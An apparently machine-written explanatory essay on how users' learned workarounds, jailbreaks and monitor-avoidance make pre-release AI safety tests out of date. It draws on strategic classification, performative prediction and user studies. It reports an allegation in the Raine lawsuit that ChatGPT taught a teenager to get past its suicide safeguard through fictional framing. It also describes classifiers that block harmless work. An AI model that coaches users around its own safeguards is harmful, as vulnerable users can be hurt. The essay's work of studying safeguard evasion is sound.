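# How users adapt to AI models after release, and what this does to safety tests

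## What does a pre-release safety test measure, and how can users make it out of date?

User adaptation is a change in how people phrase or structure requests to an AI model because of what they or others have learned about its behavior. It matters for safety because developers decide whether to release a model partly based on tests they run beforehand. In a pre-release safety test, the developer gives the model a set of requests, scores the answers by a fixed rule and calculates a figure, such as the share of harmful requests that the model answered. After release, users see the model's answers, reword their requests and tell each other what worked. The mix of requests can then move away from the mix in the test, which is known as distribution shift. Once it has moved far enough, the test is out of date because its result no longer describes the released system, even if the developer ran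 the test correctly and has not changed the model since.

### Safeguards and their two kinds of error

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help, and developers usually combine several. OpenAI's *path to astra*, which describes the safety work for the company's GPT-6 Astra model, lists three layers. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, label requests or answers as allowed or blocked. The company also looks for abuse after it happens and acts against it.

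A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, but a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests, so people can reuse and share it. The broader term "workaround" covers any learned phrasing that avoids a refusal or a warning, whether the purpose is harmful or legitimate. Developers use red teams, which are people or programs that look for such failures, before and after release.

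A safeguard's false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. Lowering one often raises the other. Anthropic tested its models on cybersecurity requests to its coding tool and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. For the more capable Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless work.

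Both rates are averages over a particular set of inputs, so they can change when the inputs change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) states that deployed classifiers rely on the assumption that future inputs will resemble the ones used to calibrate them. People trying to get past a classifier have good reason to send inputs that differ from those.

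### What a result is an estimate of

Suppose a developer gives a model 520 harmful requests and gets no harmful answers. If the true failure rate on requests of that kind were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁵²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.57%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through this case and explains that the bound applies only to the population from which the developer drew the requests. Without a further assumption linking that population to actual use, the test gives no bound on failures in actual use, because the failures may all come from kinds of requests that the test hardly sampled and that users make constantly. Kaur describes actual use as a mixture of ordinary requests, requests that resemble misuse,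 and deliberate attacks in many variants. A larger test reduces the sampling error but does not remove the difference between the two populations.

How much that gap matters depends on what the developer wants from the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, separates two goals that the usual test suites combine. One is to find the worst the model can do by stressing it in situations that will almost never arise. The other is to learn which failures will occur in use and how often.

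OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, contains good examples of worst-case testing. One evaluation uses a fixed set of attack prompts, which attacker programs wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Another lets the attacker read the model's answers and change strategy over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This is a severe standard, because a model that fails on 1% of attempts, independently each time, would fail a 50-attempt test about 40% of the time. The scores are useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but they don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. OpenAI says of its difficult prompts that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The jailbreak evaluations also leave out the production classifiers, so they measure only one layer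 of the protection that a user would meet.

To forecast how often a new model will give bad replies, Williams and colleagues took conversations that people had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The rate of bad replies is the forecast. This method has the opposite weakness to the stress test. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 90% chance of missing it. The forecast also depends on which conversations were sampled, and Williams and colleagues point out that usage changes.

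A worst-case result therefore goes out of date when someone outside finds an attack stronger than any the red team tried. A forecast can go out of date without any new discovery, if more people start using a workaround the developer already knew about.

### What users learn and how it reaches the traffic

At least four kinds of learned behavior alter the requests a model receives, and they have different consequences for a test.

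The most innocent adaptation is rephrasing a legitimate request. A pharmacist asks about overdoses, the model refuses, and she asks again, this time giving her clinical reason. A test of false positives that contains only first attempts will overstate how often people like her end up without an answer, and it will leave out the extra effort of asking again. Once everybody has learned to give a professional reason, that reason is also weaker evidence of good intent for a classifier to use.

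Once one person has found a jailbreak, any number of people can copy it without understanding the model. This is why a universal jailbreak can matter more than many narrow ones.

People also exploit quirks, which are regularities in a model's behavior that its developer did not intend. For example, a model may be more lenient in one language or answer format than in another. Users find these quirks during normal work, often without thinking about safety. A test written in only one language and one format will not reveal them.

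The last kind is avoiding a warning or a monitor. The user may already be getting the answers he wants, and instead learns which words or patterns of use lead to a warning or a closed account. This complicates measurement after release as well as before it. The number of alerts falls whether people stop misusing the model or learn to misuse it without setting them off.

Any of these behaviors can become more common in three ways. Individuals can learn from their own trials. Users can copy one another, so even a person's first request may draw on what strangers have learned. The population can also change without anyone learning anything new, as people who already had the habit arrive or people who lacked it leave. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, partly make this distinction by separating existing users who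 change their behavior from new users with other backgrounds. Comparing one month's prompts with another's mixes these two effects, so Seegmiller and Preum also group users by when they first appeared and how much they write, although they have to use internet addresses as stand-ins for people.

A developer can slow individual users' learning by making refusals less informative or limiting repeated attempts, but neither does much against a copied prompt that works the first time. When many new users arrive, the developer needs a fresh sample of traffic, and their arrival may have nothing to do with the safeguards.

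All three routes are separate from changes to the system itself. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists model updates, revised instructions and added tools alongside shifting user behavior and adapting attackers. In a live product, these tend to happen at once. Developers also change what they allow. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it kept the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, except that it allowed searches for flaws in source code at all access levels. A rise in answered requests of that type would reflect the new rule, regardless of what users had learned. To help separate the two causes, testers can rerun the original test on the current system with the original scoring. If the old result still holds but failures in use have risen, a change in inputs is a more likely cause than a change in the system.

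Safety tests also go out of date because of how developers repair and train models. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that developers repair their models against known prompts, which makes a model look safe on an old test, and that test data can leak into training. People who build these tests seem to find such problems more pressing than changes in user behavior. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which are standardized tests for comparing models. The interviewees accepted that a benchmark becomes less valid as inputs change, and one described his work as "playing catch up" with online communities that find ways round safeguards. Only one regularly updated his benchmark; the others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. Their reasons are plausible, since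 updating costs money, new data is hard to get, and they rarely hear whether anyone uses the benchmark. However, five people recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts cannot represent the field.

### A worked example

The arithmetic of a spreading workaround is simple. Imagine a model that fails on 0.1% of plainly worded harmful requests and on 60% of harmful requests that use one particular workaround. These numbers are invented for illustration. If s is the share of harmful requests that use the workaround, then

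overall failure rate = (1 − s) × 0.1% + s × 60%.

When s is 0.1%, the plain requests contribute just under 0.1% and the workaround 0.06%, for a total failure rate of about 0.16%. When s is 5%, the plain requests contribute 0.095% and the workaround 3%, for a total of about 3.1%. The failure rate is about 19 times as high, even though the model hasn't changed.

| Share of harmful requests using the workaround | Overall failure rate | Portion of failures due to the workaround |
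|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 38% |
| 1% | 0.70% | 86% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 97% |
| 20% | 12.1% | 99% |

Each time the workaround's share rises by one percentage point, the failure rate rises by about 0.6 points. Once the workaround is common, making the model handle plain requests better hardly helps. At a 5% share, eliminating every failure on plain requests would lower the total failure rate only from 3.1% to 3.0%.

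Even a perfectly representative test at launch would give little warning of the workaround's spread. Among 520 harmful requests drawn at random from launch traffic, there is a 59% chance that none uses the workaround, and a 44% chance that the model fails on none. If it fails on none, the developer could correctly report, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.57%. By the time the workaround reached 5% of harmful requests, the true rate would be more than five times that bound.

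*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry and academic consortium, reports a real measurement with the same structure. The consortium gave 264 harmful requests to eight models with public weights, first in plain words and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% overall. For violent crimes they rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so the plain-request figure was an especially poor guide where it looked most reassuring. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, perhaps because they detected the jailbreak or could not interpret the rewritten request.

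The exact sizes may not be reliable. Maple and colleagues chose the requests by hand from a screened pool, and with 24 requests per category and eight models, the 1.56% is three answers out of 192. They also used an automated judge. When they checked it against human labels on a sample of jailbroken answers, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates cannot have held across the whole benchmark, because the judge reported 18.65% of answers there as unsafe, and with those error rates it would have reported at least 37.9%.

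A paired test of this kind estimates the example's two failure rates, 0.1% and 60%. A developer can run one before release for any workaround its red team knows about. The benchmark's 18.65% is not a forecast, because the researchers chose its mix of jailbreaks and users will make their own. Neither figure gives the share s. Past traffic supplies a starting value, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, but it records what people did with an earlier model and its safeguards. The future share depends on how many people discover the workaround, whether they publish it, who adopts it and how soon the developer closes it. It also depends on the safeguard, because people who are never refused have little reason to look for a workaround.

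## How does a safeguard change the requests it receives?

How people change their requests depends on what a safeguard blocks and how hard it is to get around. The theory of strategic classification treats this as a game between a classifier's owner and the people it classifies. The more general theory of performative prediction covers models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. Researchers developed both with loans, school admissions and spam in mind, so some of the theories' assumptions fit language models badly.

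### A game between a classifier and the people it judges

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. The number of books in the parents' home is a good predictor. But books are cheap, and if parents learn that the school counts them, they can buy books that nobody reads, and the count then no longer helps the school.

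The formal game has two players, the Jury and the Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which labels each input +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). The Contestant starts with an input x, sees f, and may replace x with another input y at a cost c(x, y). His best response is the y that maximizes

f(y) − c(x, y).

A rejected Contestant gains 2 by being accepted, the difference between −1 and +1, so he changes his input only if he can reach an accepted one for less than 2. The Jury succeeds when f gives the changed input the true label of the original. This definition suits a safety classifier because a harmful request still counts as harmful after its author rewords it.

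Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game in 2004, but Hardt and colleagues wanted a game in which both players can gain. A good school and a good student both want the student admitted, just as a developer and a pharmacist both want the model to answer the pharmacist's question about overdoses.

Altering a message in this game takes effort and can also make the message less useful to its sender. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and set the cost of altering a message to reflect the revenue a spammer would lose. For example, removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of sending the message. People who disguise a request for dangerous instructions risk a similar loss, since the model may misinterpret the disguised request and answer a different question. On the Apontador data, a classifier designed to anticipate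 gaming outperformed a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were partly wrong. However, the researchers calculated the spammers' responses rather than observing them.

Finding the best classifier is easy only for some kinds of cost. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal method for "separable" costs, of the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. They prove that for general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the separable case unrealistic, because it implies that for any two inputs, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction. That is plausible for books, which parents can throw away, but less plausible for two phrasings of a request. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative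 Prediction* (2026) also calls the global optimum computationally intractable. Even a developer who knew every user's costs might be unable to compute the best safeguard.

### A filter with a threshold

Suppose a safety classifier gives each request a suspicion score and blocks those that score 60 or more. One hundred harmful requests have scores spread evenly from 50 to 90. Three quarters of that range is above 60, so the classifier blocks 75 of them in a pre-release test. After release, users learn to lower a request's score by up to 10 points with little effort. Requests that would have scored between 60 and 70 now get through, and the classifier blocks only 50.

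The developer can respond by lowering the threshold to 50. This appears to catch all 100 requests logged so far, because none of them scores below 50. But 25 of them scored between 50 and 60 from the start, so the users who wrote them had no reason to change them. Under the new threshold, those users change their requests and get through. The filter then catches 75 requests, as many as in the original test but 25 fewer than the developer would expect from the logs.

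Lowering the threshold from 60 to 50 also blocks more harmless requests, as does the deliberately wide blocking margin of Claude Fable 5. If 10,000 harmless requests arrive alongside the 100 harmful ones, and 2% of them score between 50 and 60, the new threshold blocks 200 more harmless requests to catch 25 more harmful ones. Some of the 200 users will reword their requests and get an answer. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a score of 50 perfectly separates qualified from unqualified people until people start to manipulate their scores. Some qualified people then have to make an extra effort to be accepted, because others might manipulate their scores.

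### Risk on old data and risk on induced data

In the threshold example, the same filter misses 25% of harmful requests on the old data and 50% on the data that arrive once people respond to it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give this difference a general form. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. The function D is the distribution map. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is

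PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

An ordinary pre-release test averages the same loss over an older, fixed distribution.

The data can shift without anyone trying to game the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that predicts the fastest route, which then fills with drivers who followed the prediction.

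Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, prove a limit on how much worse a model can do on the data it induces:

error on induced data ≤ error on old data + λ + d/2.

Here λ is the lowest combined error that any single model of the same type could achieve on the two distributions, and d/2 is the largest possible difference between the distributions in how often two such models disagree. The bound could turn a test result into a guarantee about use, but the developer needs induced data to calculate λ and d, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge nobody can observe before deployment.

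Chen and colleagues also allow for changes that alter the true label. In their example, a loan applicant notices that the model penalizes debt more than it rewards savings, so he uses his savings to pay off debt. This may make him a better borrower. Similarly, after a model refuses a user's request for instructions, she may ask for general safety information instead. If the model answers her, the safeguard has worked, but a log that only counts answers after refusals would record this the same way as a workaround.

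Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals in choosing a model. A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that result from its own deployment, so retraining on those data would return the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data from its own deployment. A stable safeguard can still let many harmful requests through, since stability means only that retraining on the requests it currently receives would not improve it.

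The stable and optimal prediction rules can differ. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's chance of heads depends partly on a known feature, with strength μ, and partly on the prediction itself, with strength ε. The stable rule gives the feature a weight of μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal rule gives it μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the weights are 0.25 and about 0.33. The optimal rule exaggerates the feature's effect because stronger predictions make the coin more predictable.

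### When repeated retraining settles

Developers commonly respond to distribution shift by retraining on recent data. People then respond to the new model, and the developer retrains again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance r apart, the data distributions they lead to are at most εr apart. The distance between two distributions is how far, on average, the data points must move to turn one into the other. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum. When γ is high, a modest change in the data cannot move the best model very far.

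Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which retraining never converges. In the simplest case of endless retraining, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the prediction reaches one half. The retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

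Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that repeatedly retrains a credit-scoring model. They used real data on 18,357 people, with ten features for each, and let the simulated applicants change three: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. Applicants shifted each of these in proportion to ε and to the weight the model gave it. The model settled within a few rounds of retraining when ε was small and did not settle when ε was large.

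The guarantee's condition was stricter than necessary in this simulation. Since γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, ε had to be below about 0.027, and only one of the values tested, 0.01, met that condition. The researchers also tried a procedure that adjusts the model by one small step per round. It too settled for small values of ε, although none of them met the condition for its own guarantee. Failing the condition therefore doesn't mean that retraining will go on forever. But the applicants followed a formula, so the simulation doesn't show how real people respond.

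### The Kenyan experiment

The best evidence here is a field experiment that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran in Nairobi and reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), the earlier version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They built an app resembling the Kenyan apps that grant small loans based on how applicants use their phones. It recorded when its 1,557 participants called, texted and used other apps, but not what they said or wrote.

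In some weeks, participants had no incentive to change how they used their phones. In others, the researchers paid them for a single behavior, for example 3 shillings for each text they sent, to measure how easily people could change it. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings. A typical challenge paid them if the algorithm guessed from their phone use that they had a high income, and others rewarded them for appearing intelligent or active on the phone.

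In this stage, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of rule. The standard rule used up to three behaviors that best predicted the trait. The robust rule also took account of how easily people could change each behavior. Participants were also randomly assigned either to learn only what the algorithm was trying to guess or to see the formula in plain words, with sliders for calculating their payment. An example formula in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) added 5 shillings for every ten calls a participant made and subtracted 1 for every ten texts sent. Nobody who had seen a formula later received a hidden rule for the same trait.

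| Rule | Typical error when hidden | Typical error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Björkegren and colleagues combined the three traits and measured the error in the weekly payment, which averaged about $3. Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule had an error only 8% above that of the hidden standard rule. A later analysis, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), put the two figures at 23% and 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. Disclosure clearly hurt the standard rule, but the true increase in its error could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

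Changes in particular behaviors were harder to detect. The standard income rule rewarded calls and penalized texts. Participants who could not see the rule made about 7 fewer calls a week and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded. Those who could see it made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. All four changes were small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also estimated that gaming the rule was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of ability as for someone at the 10th. They asked 177 people with varied backgrounds to predict how participants would respond. The levels of difficulty implied by these predictions correlated well with the measured ones (0.75) but were too low. Informed guesses may therefore help a developer rank the ways around a safeguard by difficulty, even if the estimate for each one is wrong.

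The most worrying result for safety testing is that a developer who chose between the rules by testing them on old data would have picked the wrong one. On data from the weeks without incentives, the standard rule had a slightly smaller error than the robust one, $3.70 against $3.75. The reversal is extreme in a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how standard methods can fail. Before people adapted, the standard rule had a squared error of 0.27 and the robust rule 9.2. Afterwards, the errors were 3,961 and 1.9.

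In that simulation, retraining the standard rule on all the data from previous rounds removed most of the damage within three rounds, bringing the error down to 4.4. Getting close to the robust rule's performance took about a thousand rounds. When retrained only on the latest round, the standard rule never stopped switching between relying heavily on an easily changed behavior and nearly ignoring it.

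### How well the theory fits language models

Hardt and colleagues assume that the Contestant knows the classifier. Users of a language model usually don't know how its safeguards work, so they are more like the Kenyan participants who weren't told the rule. But those participants were paid once, at the end of each week, while a chatbot user sees a refusal within seconds and can immediately try again. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust defense, because information can leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues add that a rule disclosed to a few people can leak to everyone. When a model with a hidden safeguard is released, its users probably start out like the participants who weren't told the rule and become more like those who were told as they share what they learn.

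Changing a request also takes less effort as people share methods. In the threshold example, suppose that getting past the filter is worth 2 to a user, and that the effort of lowering a request's suspicion score is 0.2 per point on the same scale. Users will then lower their scores by up to 10 points. If a shared method halves the effort to 0.1 per point, they will lower them by up to 20 points. With the same users' aims and the same threshold of 60, the filter will then catch only 25 of the 100 harmful requests.

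The basic version of performative prediction has no memory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, so people always respond to a model as if it were the first one deployed. Perdomo and colleagues likewise assume that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. Under that assumption, requests to an unchanged model could not keep changing as users learn. It makes more sense to treat D(θ) as the mix of requests a safeguard would receive once users had finished learning. The theory then describes that eventual mix but not how long requests take to reach it. Kehrenberg and colleagues also discuss versions with memory, which suit language models better.

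The convergence result is hardest to apply when users find a new phrasing. Blocking one popular jailbreak may take only a small change to a classifier, but everyone who used it may switch to a very different one. A small change in the model then causes a large change in the data, so ε is large. The result applies better to gradual changes in a threshold. If the developer in the example lowered the threshold from 60 to 59, only about five of the 100 harmful users would change whether they reword. Those between 59 and 60 would start, and those between 69 and 70 would stop because it no longer worked. Even then, the guarantee requires a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks generally lack.

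Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, apply the theory to jailbreaks. Their safeguard is a linear classifier of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a prompt. The developer repeatedly collects prompts written in response to the current classifier and fits a new one to them. Zhu and Han prove that this process settles if a constant K is below 1, where K limits how far the new classifier moves for a given change in the old one. K is larger when attackers respond more strongly. The number of prompts needed per round grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

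In Zhu and Han's model, however, attackers change prompts smoothly as the classifier's weights change, which rules out the sudden discovery of a new phrasing. The equations for the attackers' response also appear to have the wrong sign. Zhu and Han label malicious prompts y = −1 and count a prompt as correctly classified when y⟨w, ξ⟩ is at least 1, where w is the classifier's weights and ξ is the prompt's embedding. But their attacker chooses ξ to maximize y⟨w, ξ⟩ minus a penalty for changing the prompt, which makes a malicious prompt easier to block. An attacker trying to evade the classifier would make y⟨w, ξ⟩ smaller. The general proof does not depend on this sign, but their small numerical illustration, in which the classifier quickly settles, is weak evidence that a classifier would settle against real jailbreak attempts.

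## Do ordinary users learn to phrase requests around refusals?

Ordinary users adjust their wording to the model they are using, often within minutes, and some try again when it refuses. It is less clear whether they remember what worked and use it in later conversations, because researchers have rarely followed the same people for long.

### Learning to prompt a better model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2023 experiment with 2,059 people from the research platform Prolific. The researchers registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three OpenAI image generators, without saying which: DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with hidden rewriting, in which the language model GPT-4 reworded each prompt before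 DALL-E 3 received it.

Each participant saw a target image, such as a piece of graphic design, and had 25 minutes to get the model to reproduce it. They had to submit at least ten prompts, and the model kept no memory of earlier attempts. Everyone earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8. To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and averaged their similarity to the target, as measured by a neural network that represents images as lists of numbers. The analysis covered the 1,893 participants who completed the task properly.

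Participants using DALL-E 3 without hidden rewriting scored 0.0164 higher on average than those using DALL-E 2, a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. To separate the effect of the better model from that of better prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3. These prompts scored 0.0084 higher than they had on DALL-E 2, so the model alone accounted for about 51% of the gain. The DALL-E 3 group's prompts scored another 0.0079 higher on the same model, so changed prompts accounted for about 48%, with the remainder due to rounding.

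The DALL-E 3 group wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the gap widened over successive attempts. Their prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, which suggests that the group had learned what their own model could use. People at all skill levels seemed to adapt to a similar degree. When GPT-4 rewrote prompts without showing users, it removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, often because it added details or changed the meaning of a carefully worded prompt.

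The even split between model and prompts is uncertain. The contribution of changed prompts has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so changed prompts could account for anywhere from a small part of the gain to most of it.

The experiment shows that people without special training can adapt to a model in under half an hour when they have a clear goal, quick feedback and a reward. It doesn't show that they learn to get around refusals, because no task required it and the researchers dropped some prompts from the analysis that had triggered a safety filter. The replay does show that a safety test that only reuses requests written for an earlier model would measure the change in the model but could miss the change in how people use it.

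### What people do after a refusal

The largest study of what users do after a refusal is Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, which analyzed English conversations with 15 language models, drawn from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. It covers conversations whose opening message an automated moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared what users did next in each case. Thirteen groups of conversations, each with one model, had enough data for a precise estimate. A refusal lowered the chance that the user wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of these groups and had no clear effect in the other six.

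An automated judge then classified the 3,046 messages that users sent directly after a refusal. Of those that contained text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% escalated to tactics typical of jailbreaks. When the model had answered instead of refusing, only 6.5% of the next messages used such tactics.

These percentages describe only people who continued the conversation after a refusal. The 13 groups contain about 22,200 conversations that began with a refusal, and about 14% of them continued. At most about 11% continued with a retry, a rephrasing or an escalation. These shares understate how often people try again, because some start a new conversation. Kireyev paired nearly identical requests, one refused and one answered, and in the three largest groups both requests came from the same internet address in 77% to 84% of pairs.

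The 58% also includes both people who changed their wording and people who sent the same words again. Resending a request can succeed because the model's responses vary, but it doesn't require learning anything about phrasing. The share of users who adapted their requests is therefore unknown, and it may differ between populations. For the same version of GPT-4o, the share of conversations that continued fell by 7.6 percentage points per refusal in general traffic but only 2.9 points in a sample chosen for riskier requests.

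Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at one American university for *How students (really) use ChatGPT*. The histories contained 10,536 messages over about 13 months. ChatGPT said it could not do something in about 7% of the labeled turns. Some students reframed their request. One asked ChatGPT why it was qualified for a job as a community assistant, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer such a question and got an outline, then a sample answer. Another student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a coloring book. When it replied that it could not see images, the student insulted it and left.

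These are records of actual rephrasing, but the refusals concerned ChatGPT's abilities rather than safety, and Ammari and colleagues do not report how many students reframed their requests. They estimated that students had about 12 fewer interactions in the week after one with one standard deviation more refusals. However, a second model linked refusals to a much lower risk of stopping use, with a hazard ratio of 0.03. That estimate deserves little weight, because the model fitted 23 predictors to 36 students, and each record ended when the student donated it, whether or not the student had stopped using ChatGPT.

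Users also have good reason to doubt some refusals. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found at least one refusal in 138 (31%) of the 450 WildChat programming conversations it labeled. That rate is not typical of programming conversations, because the selection method favored ones in which the model had not simply supplied a program. The reasons the models gave for refusing were not always correct, and a user who has been wrongly told that a model can't do something may reasonably treat the next refusal as a mistake too.

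### How people feel about refusals

Experiments on the wording of refusals mostly measure attitudes. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 Americans of replies to potentially harmful requests. Participants read each request, imagined having a given harmless or malicious motive for it, and then saw one of five kinds of prewritten reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer topic, a full answer, or "partial compliance", which offered general information without usable details and without saying that it was refusing.

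Participants liked full answers best, whichever motive they had been given. Partial compliance came next and reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The type of reply, and whether it matched what participants expected, affected their perceptions far more than the motive did. Participants were reacting to an imagined situation and could not reply to the model or try again.

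*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated refusals. Each of its 599 participants rated replies to 18 factual questions, of which the system refused none, two or four. When it refused two, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Participants preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. The system refused because information was missing or conflicting, so the results may not carry over to safety refusals. The study also used prewritten replies and measured only attitudes.

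Both studies suggest that people dislike refusals enough to want a way past them, but neither shows that better-worded refusals reduce rephrasing. An explanation could even increase rephrasing, because it shows a pharmacist what context to add and someone with a harmful aim what to leave out. Partial compliance reveals less about the limit and might satisfy some users, but a pharmacist who needs a precise figure would still have reason to ask again.

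### Coded spelling on Instagram

Social media offers a longer record of people changing their language in response to a restriction. By May 2012, Instagram had announced plans to reduce content that promotes eating disorders. It blocked searches for some of the tags used on such posts and attached warnings to others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that members of pro-eating-disorder communities had adopted altered spellings of the restricted tags to get around the limits, and that these spellings became more complex over time. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used the altered spellings.

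According to Georgia Tech's own summary of the research, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), posts with altered tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community. The data do not support a conclusion as strong as the title's. The most committed members may have been the most likely to adopt the new spellings, in which case their posts would have been more extreme even if the restrictions had changed nobody's views. The study also does not show how many people stopped looking for such content once the familiar tags no longer worked.

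Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) revisited the subject in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, using more than two million posts. They found that altered spellings became more frequent and moved further from the originals over time. Newcomers drove the change by using the most heavily altered spellings from the start. Stewart and colleagues also point out that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders, so some people may have used the spellings to belong rather than to avoid a restriction.

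The comparison with language models is closest for filters that look for particular words, because a respelled hashtag gets past a blocklist much as a reworded request may get past a simple classifier. But Instagram users had to agree on a spelling to find one another's posts, so they had to share what they learned. A chatbot user can keep a successful phrasing private, so the Instagram case is better evidence that communities adapt to a restriction than that individuals do so alone.

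### The Raine lawsuit

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their complaint alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT itself taught him to get around a safeguard by telling him that it could discuss suicide for fictional or creative purposes, and that he then used this framing to obtain information it should have withheld. *The New York Times* gave a similar account of the conversations when the family sued.

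In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had bypassed its protective measures in violation of its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In both accounts, the safeguards did not always hold, but the accounts differ on why and who is responsible. If the parents' account is right, a user can learn a workaround from a model without looking for one, and a test made up of single, separate requests would not detect this.

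### Why rewording is weak evidence of bad intent

A reworded request is only a weak warning sign for developers. Kireyev found that jailbreak tactics were about three times as common after a refusal as after an answer, but most of the follow-up messages merely repeated or rephrased the request. Rephrasing can be innocent, as it was for the job applicant in the study by Ammari and colleagues.

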